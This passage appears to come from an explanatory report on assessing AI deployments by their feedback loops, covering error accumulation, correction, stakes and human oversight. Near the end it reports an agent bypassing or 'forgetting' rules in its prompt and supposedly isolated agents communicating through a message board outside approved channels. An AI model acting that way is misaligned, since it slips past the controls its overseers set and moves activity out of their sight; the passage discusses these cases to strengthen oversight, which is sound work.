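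The model can help determine how often the accountant should review the entries. If the agent makes 20 entries a day, a daily review corresponds to a reset every 20 steps and a weekly review to one every 100. With an error rate of 1% and no recovery, the weekly review would leave nearly four times as many wrong entries over 1,000 steps as the daily review. This assumes that the accountant finds every mistake and that each entry depends on the earlier ones. The second assumption will be true of only some categories.

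The hiring model changes more slowly but is harder to correct. Its developers can restore an earlier version if they kept it and the original data, but they can't give last year's rejected applicants the jobs. For later versions, the company could gather evidence that doesn't depend on the model by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants, regardless of their ranking, and hiring those who do well. It should also measure accuracy separately for small groups, because retraining can make the model worse at rare cases while barely changing its average accuracy.

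Training on AI-generated data doesn't always create a loop. *The Collapse of GPT*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a network trained to recognise cancer from a mix of real and synthetic medical images. Adding synthetic images only once doesn't risk model collapse, which requires repeated steps that each depend on the previous step's output. An assessor should classify such a network by how its diagnoses are used, rather than by where its training data came from.

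### Severity and single decisions

One objection is that the severity of mistakes matters more than loop structure. A closed-loop agent that keeps the minutes of internal meetings could make hundreds of mistakes without much harm, while an open-loop system that reads medical scans could harm a patient with its first mistake. If 901 wrong steps cost 1 euro each and ten independent mistakes cost 1,000 euros each, the independent mistakes cost about 11 times as much in total.

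This is a good reason not to use the four classes as a ranking of danger. Industrial safety standards avoid the problem by separating two decisions. Engineers first decide how often they can tolerate a hazard, based on the harm it would do. They then use the demand mode to choose which failure measure to compare with that limit. Similarly, a company could decide how many mistakes it can accept based on their severity, then use the loop class to choose tests that can show the deployment stays below that number. A company that skipped the classes might accept a severe risk based on an error rate that holds only for the first few steps.

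Another objection is that a single decision can be catastrophic even if its output never returns as input. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished low-stakes settings, where a small number of decisions can't matter much and people care only about average performance over a long period. That period must be long compared with the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system, so that people can correct bad behaviour before it does lasting damage.

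The presence of a loop doesn't determine whether a setting is low-stakes. The ledger agent is in a fairly low-stakes setting if it only drafts entries for an accountant to review. A classifier that decides which chemicals a warehouse may store together is in a high-stakes setting, even if its inputs are independent. If one in 100,000 of its decisions would cause an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion over 10,000 decisions is about 10%.

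Testing could hardly rule out such a risk, because the company would need about 300,000 test cases without a dangerous mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000. The company would do better to add a check before each dangerous decision, such as a fixed list of chemicals that must never be stored together. The first class therefore needs a separate note on whether any single output could do lasting harm. The lasting class already covers whether a loop could do lasting harm, but the company still has to ask how severe that harm would be.

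### When permissions change

A class describes a deployment on the day of the assessment, and small changes can move the deployment to another class. Giving the ledger agent access to the payment system moves it from the resettable class to the lasting one. Letting it save notes creates a new channel, and getting bank statements less often makes a check slower. Even an apparent improvement can matter, because replacing a model that stopped every day with a better one that works for a month without stopping removes a daily reset.

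IMDA recommends a process for managing such changes, because a small change can have an outsized effect in a complex system. For loop classes, the approval could list the channels, permissions, checks and reset intervals it depends on, and expire when any of them changes. Technical limits are better suited to enforcing these conditions than instructions to the agent. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt, and recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible. For example, a payment system that rejects the agent's credentials will still reject them no matter how the agent's context changes.

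Channels can also appear without anyone's permission, as when supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated through a message board. A list of approved permissions would not have included that route, so the company has to compare the agent's actual activity with the list and periodically trace outputs again.

Human checks can weaken even when permissions stay the same. People who approve many correct proposals may start approving them without reading, a tendency known as automation bias. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. The override rate may fall because the agent has improved or because reviewers have stopped looking. The company can tell which by adding a few deliberately wrong payments to the queue, with a safeguard against sending them, and counting how many the reviewers reject.
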